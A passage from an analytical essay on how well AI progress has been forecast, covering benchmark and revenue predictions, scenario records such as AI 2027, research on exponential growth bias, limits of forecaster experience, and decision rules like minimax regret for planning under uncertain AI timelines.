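| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
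| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two starting scores appear where OpenAI's o3 raised the record while the survey was open. The respondents did well on the benchmarks, with some forecasts too high and others too low. They did much worse on effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost twice what they expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected.

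The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 because of two errors of about equal size. First, the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Second, the respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the figure they had, but it grew 4.75-fold from the true one, which is 1.4 times as much growth. An up-to-date starting figure would have removed about half of the total error (on a logarithmic scale) without any insight into AI.

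Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. OpenAI reserves that level for models that could help an expert invent a new threat or give real help to someone with basic training. Many respondents had reasoned that AI could hardly invent new threats, and overlooked the help it could give to novices.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than others at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. Accuracy in such predictions is therefore weak evidence of who is right about when human-level machines will arrive, since two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about how much those scores matter.

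### Mathematics

Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. According to Todd, in a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize Problem. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in the field. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list, followed in November.

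The LEAP experts came closer, but their question was easier because it also counted substantial help from AI. In 2025 they gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, and Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. One event is evidence against a 10% forecast but cannot refute it, because one such forecast in ten should come true. Someone who had said 50% gave the event five times the probability that the experts did, so the outcome shifts the odds by a factor of five in that forecaster's favor.

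In their written reasons, the optimistic panelists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. It later emerged that he meant Navier–Stokes. One sceptic cited the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. Hassabis was wrong about the date by a couple of months, and wrong about which company would succeed. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a similarly bold forecast about mathematics in July 2025, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

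The experts' forecasts were much further off for this step than for the benchmark. They expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath at the end of 2030, about four years too late. A straight line between their answers for 2030 and 2040 gives even odds on a Millennium problem in about 2038, nearly twelve years too late. This fits premise 3, because a FrontierMath problem has a known answer and a Millennium problem did not. Todd had expected a wider gap between the two kinds of problem, and many panelists probably had too.

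### Forecasts that were too fast

Overestimates have a longer history. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, and the prediction about mathematics was also decades too early. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

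Driverless cars are the standard modern example. One LEAP panelist counted more than 15 years of research and $100 billion of investment, yet the institute estimates that the cars provided only about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Another panelist wrote that widespread driverless cars had always looked nearer than they turned out to be. The median expert nevertheless expected the share to reach 7% in 2027, compared with 5% for the public and 2% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' caution made their benchmark forecasts less accurate, and the 2027 share will show whether it suits driverless cars, whose adoption also depends on snow, regulators and the price of the cars.

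One superforecaster explains his numbers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He expects 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, roughly a doubling every year. He also worries that an accident could bring a regulatory backlash and a year without growth, which would halve his 2030 forecast to under 9%.

Company leaders have made some of the fastest forecasts, and *Introducing LEAP* lists several alongside the panel's. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, but it did not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. He has another year, but Epoch's tests on its own employees' work suggest that AI is still some way from that. One LEAP panelist called his forecast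 that AI would write 90% of code within six months "a fantastic dud". It is too early to judge Sam Altman's forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive during Donald Trump's second term, or Hassabis's that it would arrive five to ten years from August 2025.

Todd suggests adjusting company leaders' forecasts, because what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. This rule would have worked well recently, but it was drawn up after the outcomes were known. It also gives a wide range. If forecasts of several years could also take up to three times as long, which Todd doesn't claim, Amodei's forecast for 2027 could come true as late as the end of 2033.

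### Two scenarios

A scenario tells a dated story instead of answering separate questions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes the next five years one by one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who didn't check the date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

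*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) sorts the claims in Kokotajlo's forecast by subject. Kokotajlo was right that text-prediction programs would turn into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and then into agents. He was also about right that the largest training run of 2024 would use 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and he foresaw that companies would have to decide what their chatbots should say about their own feelings. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. He expected a large surge of AI propaganda, AI systems that shift people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, one of them perhaps Christian. He has since said that he got propaganda wrong and was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

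*AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Something that takes two years in the scenario would take about 37 months at 65% of its pace and about 27 months at 90%.

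The February grade may have been too harsh. The authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers when they wrote the scenario. Their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original one for early 2025, so real progress during the year added very little to the grade, as the AI Futures Project later pointed out. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then, according to Todd. He also notes that *AI 2027* shows the course its authors thought most likely, which is faster than their median forecast.

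*AI 2027* got its clearest political forecast wrong. It predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by the middle of 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's eight major predictions on track and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade, an outcome that depends on business strategy and national policy as much as on technology.

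### Nardo's argument about politics

In Nardo's reading of these records, the forecasters who did well had an edge, or "alpha" in investors' terms, because they took straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously when others found the results absurd. Nardo thinks that politics, the economy and culture, which have no such lines, will increasingly decide how AI turns out. A forecaster may know the time horizon for 2028 to within a factor of two and still have no idea whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, or whether lost jobs will cause a populist backlash and against whom.

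Nardo also thinks forecasts have become less precise. In 2021 Kokotajlo spent a weekend writing a single story about the next five years. In 2025 a team spent months on a forecast that looked two years ahead, and produced broad probability distributions and separate cases for whether the companies agree to slow down.

This last point is the weakest. A single story without probabilities looks precise however uncertain its author is, so the wider ranges may only show that the team was more careful about stating its uncertainty. The evidence on hits and misses is also thin, since it comes mainly from two scenarios with the same lead author. And some political questions can be forecast. The superforecasters earned their name in tournaments about geopolitics, though those tournaments used short questions with clear answers, unlike the questions on Nardo's list.

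But the main argument holds up fairly well. Respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast benchmark results much more accurately than revenue and public concern. Politics also affects the technical forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a treaty or a court order could make all of them wrong even if the project was right about the technology.

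### Jobs, output and the date of AGI

Forecasts of little economic change have done well so far. Todd, like most forecasters, had expected no large effects on employment or gross domestic product by now, and there have been none. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, but less strongly than a surprising forecast would have, because someone who predicts a normal year for the economy will be right nearly every time until the year a large change comes.

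The LEAP experts expect AI to have a modest effect on US white-collar employment. Their median forecast is that employment will grow 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. A quarter of them expect it to shrink by more than 4%.

In the survey of April and May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey's very demanding definition of AGI helps explain why these dates seem late for a year in which AI settled famous open problems. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that outdid nearly every programmer, lawyer and accountant would not qualify if good therapists were still better than it. More than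 half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

The dates are conditional as well. Panelists gave them on the assumption that AGI comes before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and even odds only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

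The panel's expectations of AI's effect on society had changed little by then. In both 2025 and 2026, the institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

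### How the questions affect the score

Most recent scorecards suggest that forecasters underestimate AI, but part of this impression comes from the way people choose and grade the questions.

Any scorecard that includes open questions will show too many underestimates, because a forecast can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it but can't be proved too high until its deadline. In October 2026 Todd could already see that the FrontierMath forecasts for 2030 were too low, but nobody can yet mark the experts' forecast of 7% for driverless cars in 2027 as too high. Forecasts of record scores add to this bias because records never fall. When the record stood at 19%, a forecast of 31% could turn out at most 12 points too high but as much as 69 points too low.

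The forecast errors are also correlated. The same few models set the records on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, so one unexpectedly strong model can make three forecasts wrong at once.

How accurate forecasts look also depends on what they measure. Researchers build benchmarks for abilities that AI seems likely to gain, and developers work to raise the scores. In a forecasting tournament with prize money on the website Metaculus, participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, according to an analysis on Open Philanthropy's website. Different questions can even lead to opposite conclusions about the same period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry, and found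 their overall record at first sight "just right". An article co-written by the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both can be true, because the survey also covered physical tasks like folding laundry, which AI had not yet mastered.

Tests can change after people have made their forecasts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, so the panel had forecast results on a different version from the one in use by September. Small tests can also mislead, because a few problems change the score a lot. A reader noted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro meant five problems out of 15. Todd reports 53% by the end of 2025, which would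 be three more problems on a set of that size.

Seeing a starting figure can pull forecasters' answers towards it. Sarma and colleagues list this effect, called anchoring, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The LEAP panel saw a FrontierMath record of 19%, from Epoch's own test of a different model, and predicted 31% for the end of 2025. Respondents to AI Digest's survey, some of whom saw 24%, predicted 40% for the same date, although they answered months earlier.

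The wording of one question caused the panel's most awkward problem. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, and asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. It first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. But a person who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most will choose another description. The institute changed its wording after readers objected. Another objection, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, is that even the slow scenario was optimistic. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, so panelists who expected less than that had no suitable option.

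## What experience teaches a forecaster, and what it does not

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and has forecast AI professionally for years, predicted what AI's 50% time horizon for software engineering would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that the longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and that the long-run trend pointed to a little less than 20 hours by December. She set her median above the trend because growth might have sped up recently.

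In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take this noisy estimate literally. But METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess for the time horizon by then was over 100 hours.

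The doubling formula shows how much her view of the growth rate had changed. Her original forecast of 24 hours at the end of 2026 required the horizon to double about every six months from 5.3 hours in late November 2025. Her 80th percentile of 40 hours required a doubling every 4.5 months, so she had given only a 20% chance to anything faster, and METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months. Her revised guess requires a doubling every 3.5 months from February's 12 hours, almost exactly the pace METR reported in November. That starting point may still be too high, since at 3.6 months per doubling, the November 2025 measurement leads to just under 70 hours at the end of 2026.

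Cotra was also unsure what a figure like 100 hours would mean, since people rarely do such long tasks in one piece. A colleague suggests measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, this hardly differs from the time one person needs, but for long projects the two could soon differ greatly. If the colleague is right, the usual time horizon should now start to grow faster than exponentially, and she thinks this makes it very hard to put an upper limit on what agents will do by December.

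A forecaster therefore has to estimate how capable AI will be and what that level of capability will mean in practice. Experience helps much more with the first estimate than with the second.

### Misjudging the curve

Most people are very bad at extending an exponential curve by intuition. They tend to underestimate it, which psychologists call *exponential growth bias*. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people growing series of numbers, or graphs of them, and asked for a later value. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives an example of such a series: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for 1971 to 1975. The best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

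The answers in the 1975 study fitted a simple model. People multiplied by the same factor at every step, as they should, but the factor was far too small. If the true factor is e^b, they used

α · e^(βb),

where β is the share of the growth rate that they took into account and α is a general willingness to name large numbers. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, a person with a β of 0.20 would predict about 400 for 1980, and a person with a β of 0.04 would predict about 180.

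Experience improved the answers mainly by raising α. People with experience were more willing to give large numbers, but they were hardly more sensitive to how fast the series grew. Similarly, someone who has underestimated AI progress several times and now adds a bit to every forecast may have learned only to guess higher, without getting better at judging how fast capabilities grow.

Following a trend closely doesn't necessarily help either. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) showed 128 psychology students the same growth in three, five or seven data points. Those who saw seven points predicted values about a third as large as those who saw three did. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they thought people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the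 numbers are closer together. Someone who reads about every new AI model also sees many small steps, and may get a weaker impression of growth than someone who looks once a year. However, the students had only 20 seconds per problem, and an analyst with time to draw a chart might do better.

People also show exponential growth bias when they handle money. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys that asked people how much they would repay in total for a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to pay $1,200 might say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and so owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. They also benefited more from financial advice, which suggests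 that other people's calculations can partly make up for poor intuition.

#### Experiments during the pandemic

In March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were closed, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students about an imaginary country with 974 infections (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Each student saw one of four versions of the same problem and was not supposed to use a calculator.

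| Growth | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

If cases rose each day by 26% of the original number, without compounding, there would be about 8,600 after a month. The median answer of 15,000 was not far from that. Reaching the correct answer takes ten doublings, as many as would occur in three years at METR's latest pace.

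The students predicted dates better than levels, and dates are also less sensitive to errors in the growth rate. Timmers and Wagenaar had found a similar result with falling series, where students asked when a process would reach a certain level did better than those asked to predict its level in 1980. A public official who wants to explain AI progress should therefore give a doubling time and ask when AI will reach a threshold.

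Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. When asked for the number of cases, between 83% and 91% of them believed that others had answered too low, though most had done so themselves. They also underestimated the benefit of slower growth. Cutting the country's growth from 26% to 9% a day would avoid about 985,000 cases in a month, but the median student who saw these percentages answered 8,600.

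People can even live through exponential growth without noticing that it is exponential. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), Americans estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guess was too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

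#### Whether teaching helps

In a second study, Lammers and colleagues gave some participants a three-sentence warning that many people forget how the spread speeds up, and that cases were doubling every three days. The warning partly corrected their estimates of recent growth. In a third study, everyone knew the current number of cases and the doubling time, and predicted the number 15 days later. Participants who first estimated the number at four earlier points, three days apart, gave final answers 2.7 times as high as the others'. Both methods also increased support for social distancing.

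Earlier attempts to teach people to avoid the bias had mostly failed, and Schonger and Sele describe the evidence on teaching as mixed. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their participants were unusually receptive because the virus threatened them personally. If so, a lesson about AI might work less well on people who don't yet feel affected by it.

Better charts help as well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend a cloud of points. People extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth, and both mathematical knowledge and a logarithmic scale reduced the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people made the same mistake even though the pandemic had made them very aware of exponential growth, and their errors were largest on linear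 scales. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), a short lesson improved people's reading of such graphs and helped those with a better mathematical education most.

Exponential growth bias probably matters less among professional forecasters, who can calculate growth with a formula, than among the voters and officials who decide what to do about a forecast. But a formula has limits. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that a pocket calculator can remove arithmetical errors about growth but not conceptual ones, such as a general misunderstanding of how growth works.

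### Todd's two mistakes

Cotra knows the mathematics of doubling well, but she still underestimated the pace because she had trouble deciding which trend to extend. Todd describes the same problem. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older pace, so he often forecast about halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, and he had also given too little weight to further acceleration.

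Todd's other mistake was to read percentage scores linearly. When a benchmark score follows a steady trend on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had thought of the first rise as more like one from 10% to 12%. His correction works only for low scores, since a score of 60% cannot double. A forecaster can avoid this limit by using odds, as METR does in its success curve. When the odds of a correct answer double, a score of 2% becomes 4%, 10% becomes 18%, 50% becomes 67% and 90% becomes 95%.

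Todd writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is the best evidence against premise 4, because he learned from his errors within a year while AI was changing fast. But this is one person's account of a handful of forecasts, some of which have not come due. He expected the 80% time horizon to reach six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine, when most forecasters expected about three. In October he thought this was on track, but the horizon had already reached 3.1 hours by early May. If it also doubles every 3.6 months, it passed six hours in August and nine in late October, and even his improved forecast was too low. His median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which he says might have been overoptimistic.

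The rule Todd learned, to trust the recent trend, is also reliable only while the trend continues. In 2025 it would have given him a better forecast than averaging. But a forecaster who applies it just before growth levels off will be wrong by more than one who averages, and nothing in Todd's experience so far shows how to tell when that is about to happen.

### What a point on the curve will mean

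Suppose a health minister correctly calculates that her country will have a million infections in a month, but still needs to know whether the hospitals will cope. Doctors can help her because the thousandth patient falls ill in much the same way as the first. They know roughly what share of patients need a bed, so she can compare the number of beds needed with the number available. A hospital system's collapse is a change in kind that the infection curve doesn't show, but experience with a small number of patients helps predict it.

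An AI forecaster has less to go on, because a system with ten times the current time horizon may do things that no earlier system did, not just more of what today's systems do. Nobody knows where the important thresholds are either, such as how reliable an agent must be before companies stop checking its work.

Todd's 7% estimate for a Millennium Prize Problem was wrong because he expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly than they did, and the gap between problems with known answers and open ones to be wider than it was. A better reading of percentage scores would have corrected only the first error. Even if he had known in 2025 that the FrontierMath score would be 94% in September 2026, he would still have had to guess whether a system with that score could settle the Navier–Stokes problem. No system had come close to that score or to settling the problem, so he had no cases to learn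 from.

Cotra had a similar problem when forecasting the whole research process. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. Other forecasters, including some who generally expect faster progress than she does, told her this seemed a bit high. After February, 10% seemed about right to her again. She still thought that full automation would need a surprising amount of progress in research judgement and creativity, but for the first time she saw no solid trend she could use to rule it out. She could use her knowledge of time horizons to predict that agents would handle longer tasks, but not to work out how long a task an agent must handle before it has good judgement, or whether the two are connected at all.

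### Regularity and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied how experts such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that experience produces trustworthy intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to give reliable signs of what will happen next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Without these conditions, an expert can be very confident and have no skill. Long-range political forecasters lack the practice that firefighters get from seeing many fires and soon finding out whether they were right.

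Short-range forecasts of AI meet the two conditions fairly well. Time horizons have followed a regular pattern since 2019, and a forecaster who predicts the next model's score learns the result within months. Longer forecasts get feedback later, and the feedback is less useful the more AI has changed in the meantime. Over a one-year forecast, time horizons double 1.7 times if each doubling takes seven months, and 3.3 times if it takes 3.6 months. If the faster pace lasted, they would grow about 100,000-fold before a forecaster could check a five-year forecast, and the lesson would be about systems that hardly anyone still used.

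People who work with AI every day get quick feedback about what it can do. An employee who has checked a model's charts for a month has a good idea of when to trust them. But this knowledge becomes outdated with the next generation of models, and it helps little with tasks that nobody has yet given to an AI.

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes how success with short-term questions can make a forecaster worse at long-term ones. For example, forecasters learn that things usually change more slowly than people think. This is a good rule for questions about the next few months but may be a bad one for the next ten years. It is especially risky for forecasters who don't know where the rule came from, because they can't tell when it stops applying.

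Sempere's example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. On average it takes 50 years to occur, and until then a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 82%, so a decade of results would usually favour the wrong forecaster. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, hardly improves matters. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Over 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, the correct forecaster collects

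49 · 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.98

penalty points, and the one who always said 0% collects exactly 1. Even after the catastrophe, their records look almost the same. A good record over several quiet years therefore says very little about how well someone would foresee a sudden change from AI.

Groups of forecasters who have done well on short-term questions also disagree about AI. Sempere reports that Samotsvety expects relatively large changes from it, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its study of existential risk expected less. Their short-term records can't show which group is right. For some outcomes, such as humanity's permanent loss of control to AI, forecasters would get feedback only when it was too late to use it. And if a high forecast leads people to prevent a disaster, nobody can tell afterwards whether the forecast was correct.

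Sempere worries most that a forecaster may not have thought of the right hypothesis. Even someone who updates probabilities perfectly can't assign the right one to a possibility they haven't considered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, did not foresee the rise of large language models. Its researchers had thought about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone, but their experience did not help them with the kind of system that arrived.

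### The skills that carry over

The record of long-range forecasts outside AI is mixed. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, as finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years out. In a later study of slow-moving political variables, experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 on forecasts 25 years ahead, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better). Long-range forecasting seems to work where the world changes slowly, so the later result gives little reason to trust long-range forecasts of AI.

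Knowledge of a field still helps somewhat. Sempere also cites Dan Luu's review of people who made many predictions about technology. The more accurate ones knew their subject in depth and tended to learn from past errors, while the poor ones applied a few big ideas to everything and seldom examined their failures. Todd's article of March 2025 is a small example from AI. He argued that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents would all keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. His account of what drives progress has held up better than his figures for the end of 2026, about half of which were too low.

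This kind of knowledge carries over to higher levels of capability as long as the same methods drive progress. The mathematics of growth carries over completely, because a doubling has the same effect at 100 hours as at four minutes. So do the habits of writing forecasts down and checking them for consistent errors in one direction. A forecaster's sense of which tasks are hard for AI, what a given score means and how quickly people will respond comes from experience with particular systems and must be relearned when they change. Premise 4 is therefore right that experience carries over only in part, but enough does to make forecasts of the next year or so useful.

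Sempere warns against abandoning forecasting because of its weaknesses, since alternatives such as scenario planning might be worse. Scenario planners may assume even more strongly that they know the shape of future events, and may have no way of noticing when all their scenarios are wrong.

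## Betting on good and bad outcomes at once

Forecasts of the next year of AI progress are useful, but many decisions require looking much further ahead. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against planning around a single best-guess date. He forecasts when AI will be transformative, by which he means that it could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that it is doubling the pace of science and technology. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range is three to a hundred years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126.

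Ord argues for such a wide range because well-informed people disagree by decades and most of them are unsure themselves. Anyone with a narrow range must be almost certain that everyone outside it is wrong. Kokotajlo is known for early dates, and when Ord wrote, his most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord divides this forecast by American presidential term, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. By this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would probably have planned for the wrong one.

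Events since March are a reason to move such ranges earlier, but the ranges are still wide. The AI Futures Project now expects companies to prefer AI researchers to human ones in 2027, while the LEAP experts' median date for AGI in the spring was 2050. These are different milestones, but that explains only part of the gap.

Ord warns officials against two mistakes. The first is to pick the most convenient date from the wide range that experts can't rule out. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find that credible. The second is to wait until the uncertainty is gone. Ord thinks it will probably last until the events are already under way, when a government would have only its crudest responses left.

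Slow projects can also be worth doing when transformative AI could arrive at any point in a wide range of dates. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to having an effect, and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the chance were one in two, it would keep only half, but a book three times as valuable as the author's next best project would still be worth writing. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time.

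### Choosing between plans

Suppose a government has three plans for transformative AI, and its advisers have scored each plan from 0 to 100 for an early, a middle and a late arrival. The scores below are invented.

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value at 20/30/50 | Expected value at 40/30/30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for early arrival | 90 | 30 | 10 | 32 | 48 | 90 |
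| Plan for late arrival | 0 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 45 | 90 |
| Mixed plan | 60 | 50 | 60 | 57 | 57 | 40 |

The usual rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected value. To find it, the advisers multiply each plan's score for each arrival time by the probability of that arrival time, then add up the results. If the probabilities of early, middle and late arrival are 20%, 30% and 50%, the late plan comes first with 65 points, against 57 for the mixed plan. If they are 40%, 30% and 30%, the mixed plan comes first with 57 and the late plan comes last. Informed people disagree about AI by more than the 20 percentage points that moved from late to early arrival in this example.

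Another rule, *minimax regret*, doesn't use probabilities. It goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, and it picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's *regret* in a given case is the gap between its score and the best score any plan gets in that case. The late plan scores 0 if AI comes early, when the best plan scores 90, so its regret there is 90. The mixed plan's regrets in the three cases are 30, 0 and 40. Its largest regret, 40, is smaller than any other plan's, so the government picks the mixed plan.

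A drawback of minimax regret is that adding a plan the government won't choose can change which of the other plans the rule picks. Suppose an adviser proposes a fourth, reckless plan that scores −20, 0 and 200. The best score for a late arrival is now 200, so the largest regret rises to 140 for the mixed plan but only to 100 for the late plan. The reckless plan's largest regret is 110, so the rule now picks the late plan. Anyone who uses the rule has to be careful about which options are on the list.

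The mixed plan's success also depends on the assumption that the government would do the most useful parts of both plans first. If it instead gave half its budget to each plan, and each half produced half the benefit, the scores would be 45, 40 and 55. The expected value could then never exceed that of the better plan, because the average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. Splitting effort raises the expected value only if the first part of the effort in each direction achieves more than the last.

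#### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. A plan is robust if it does well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. Analysts take a proposed plan and run it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the combinations under which it fails, change the plan, and test it again. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different plan to be better.

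In the government's table, if the chance of a middle arrival stays at 30%, the mixed plan has the highest expected value whenever the chance of an early arrival is between 28% and 51%. An official who puts the chance of an early arrival at 30% and a colleague who puts it at 50% should therefore choose the same plan, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. For estimates from 20% to 60%, the mixed plan is never more than 8 points below the best plan, while the early plan can fall 33 points short and the late plan 39.

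This is a large part of the method's appeal in politics. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that methods of this kind can repair the broken conversation between experts, officials and the public. But someone still has to use judgement to choose the scores and the list of futures, and a plan that is robust across every future on the list can fail in one that nobody thought of.

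Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies in a similar way. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a very different technology. Other policies depend on timing. Strict near-term safety requirements assume an early arrival, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes a late one. The researchers recommend that governments pursue the first group whatever their views on timing, and be open about the assumptions behind the other policies so that they can revise those policies.

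### How large a hedge should be

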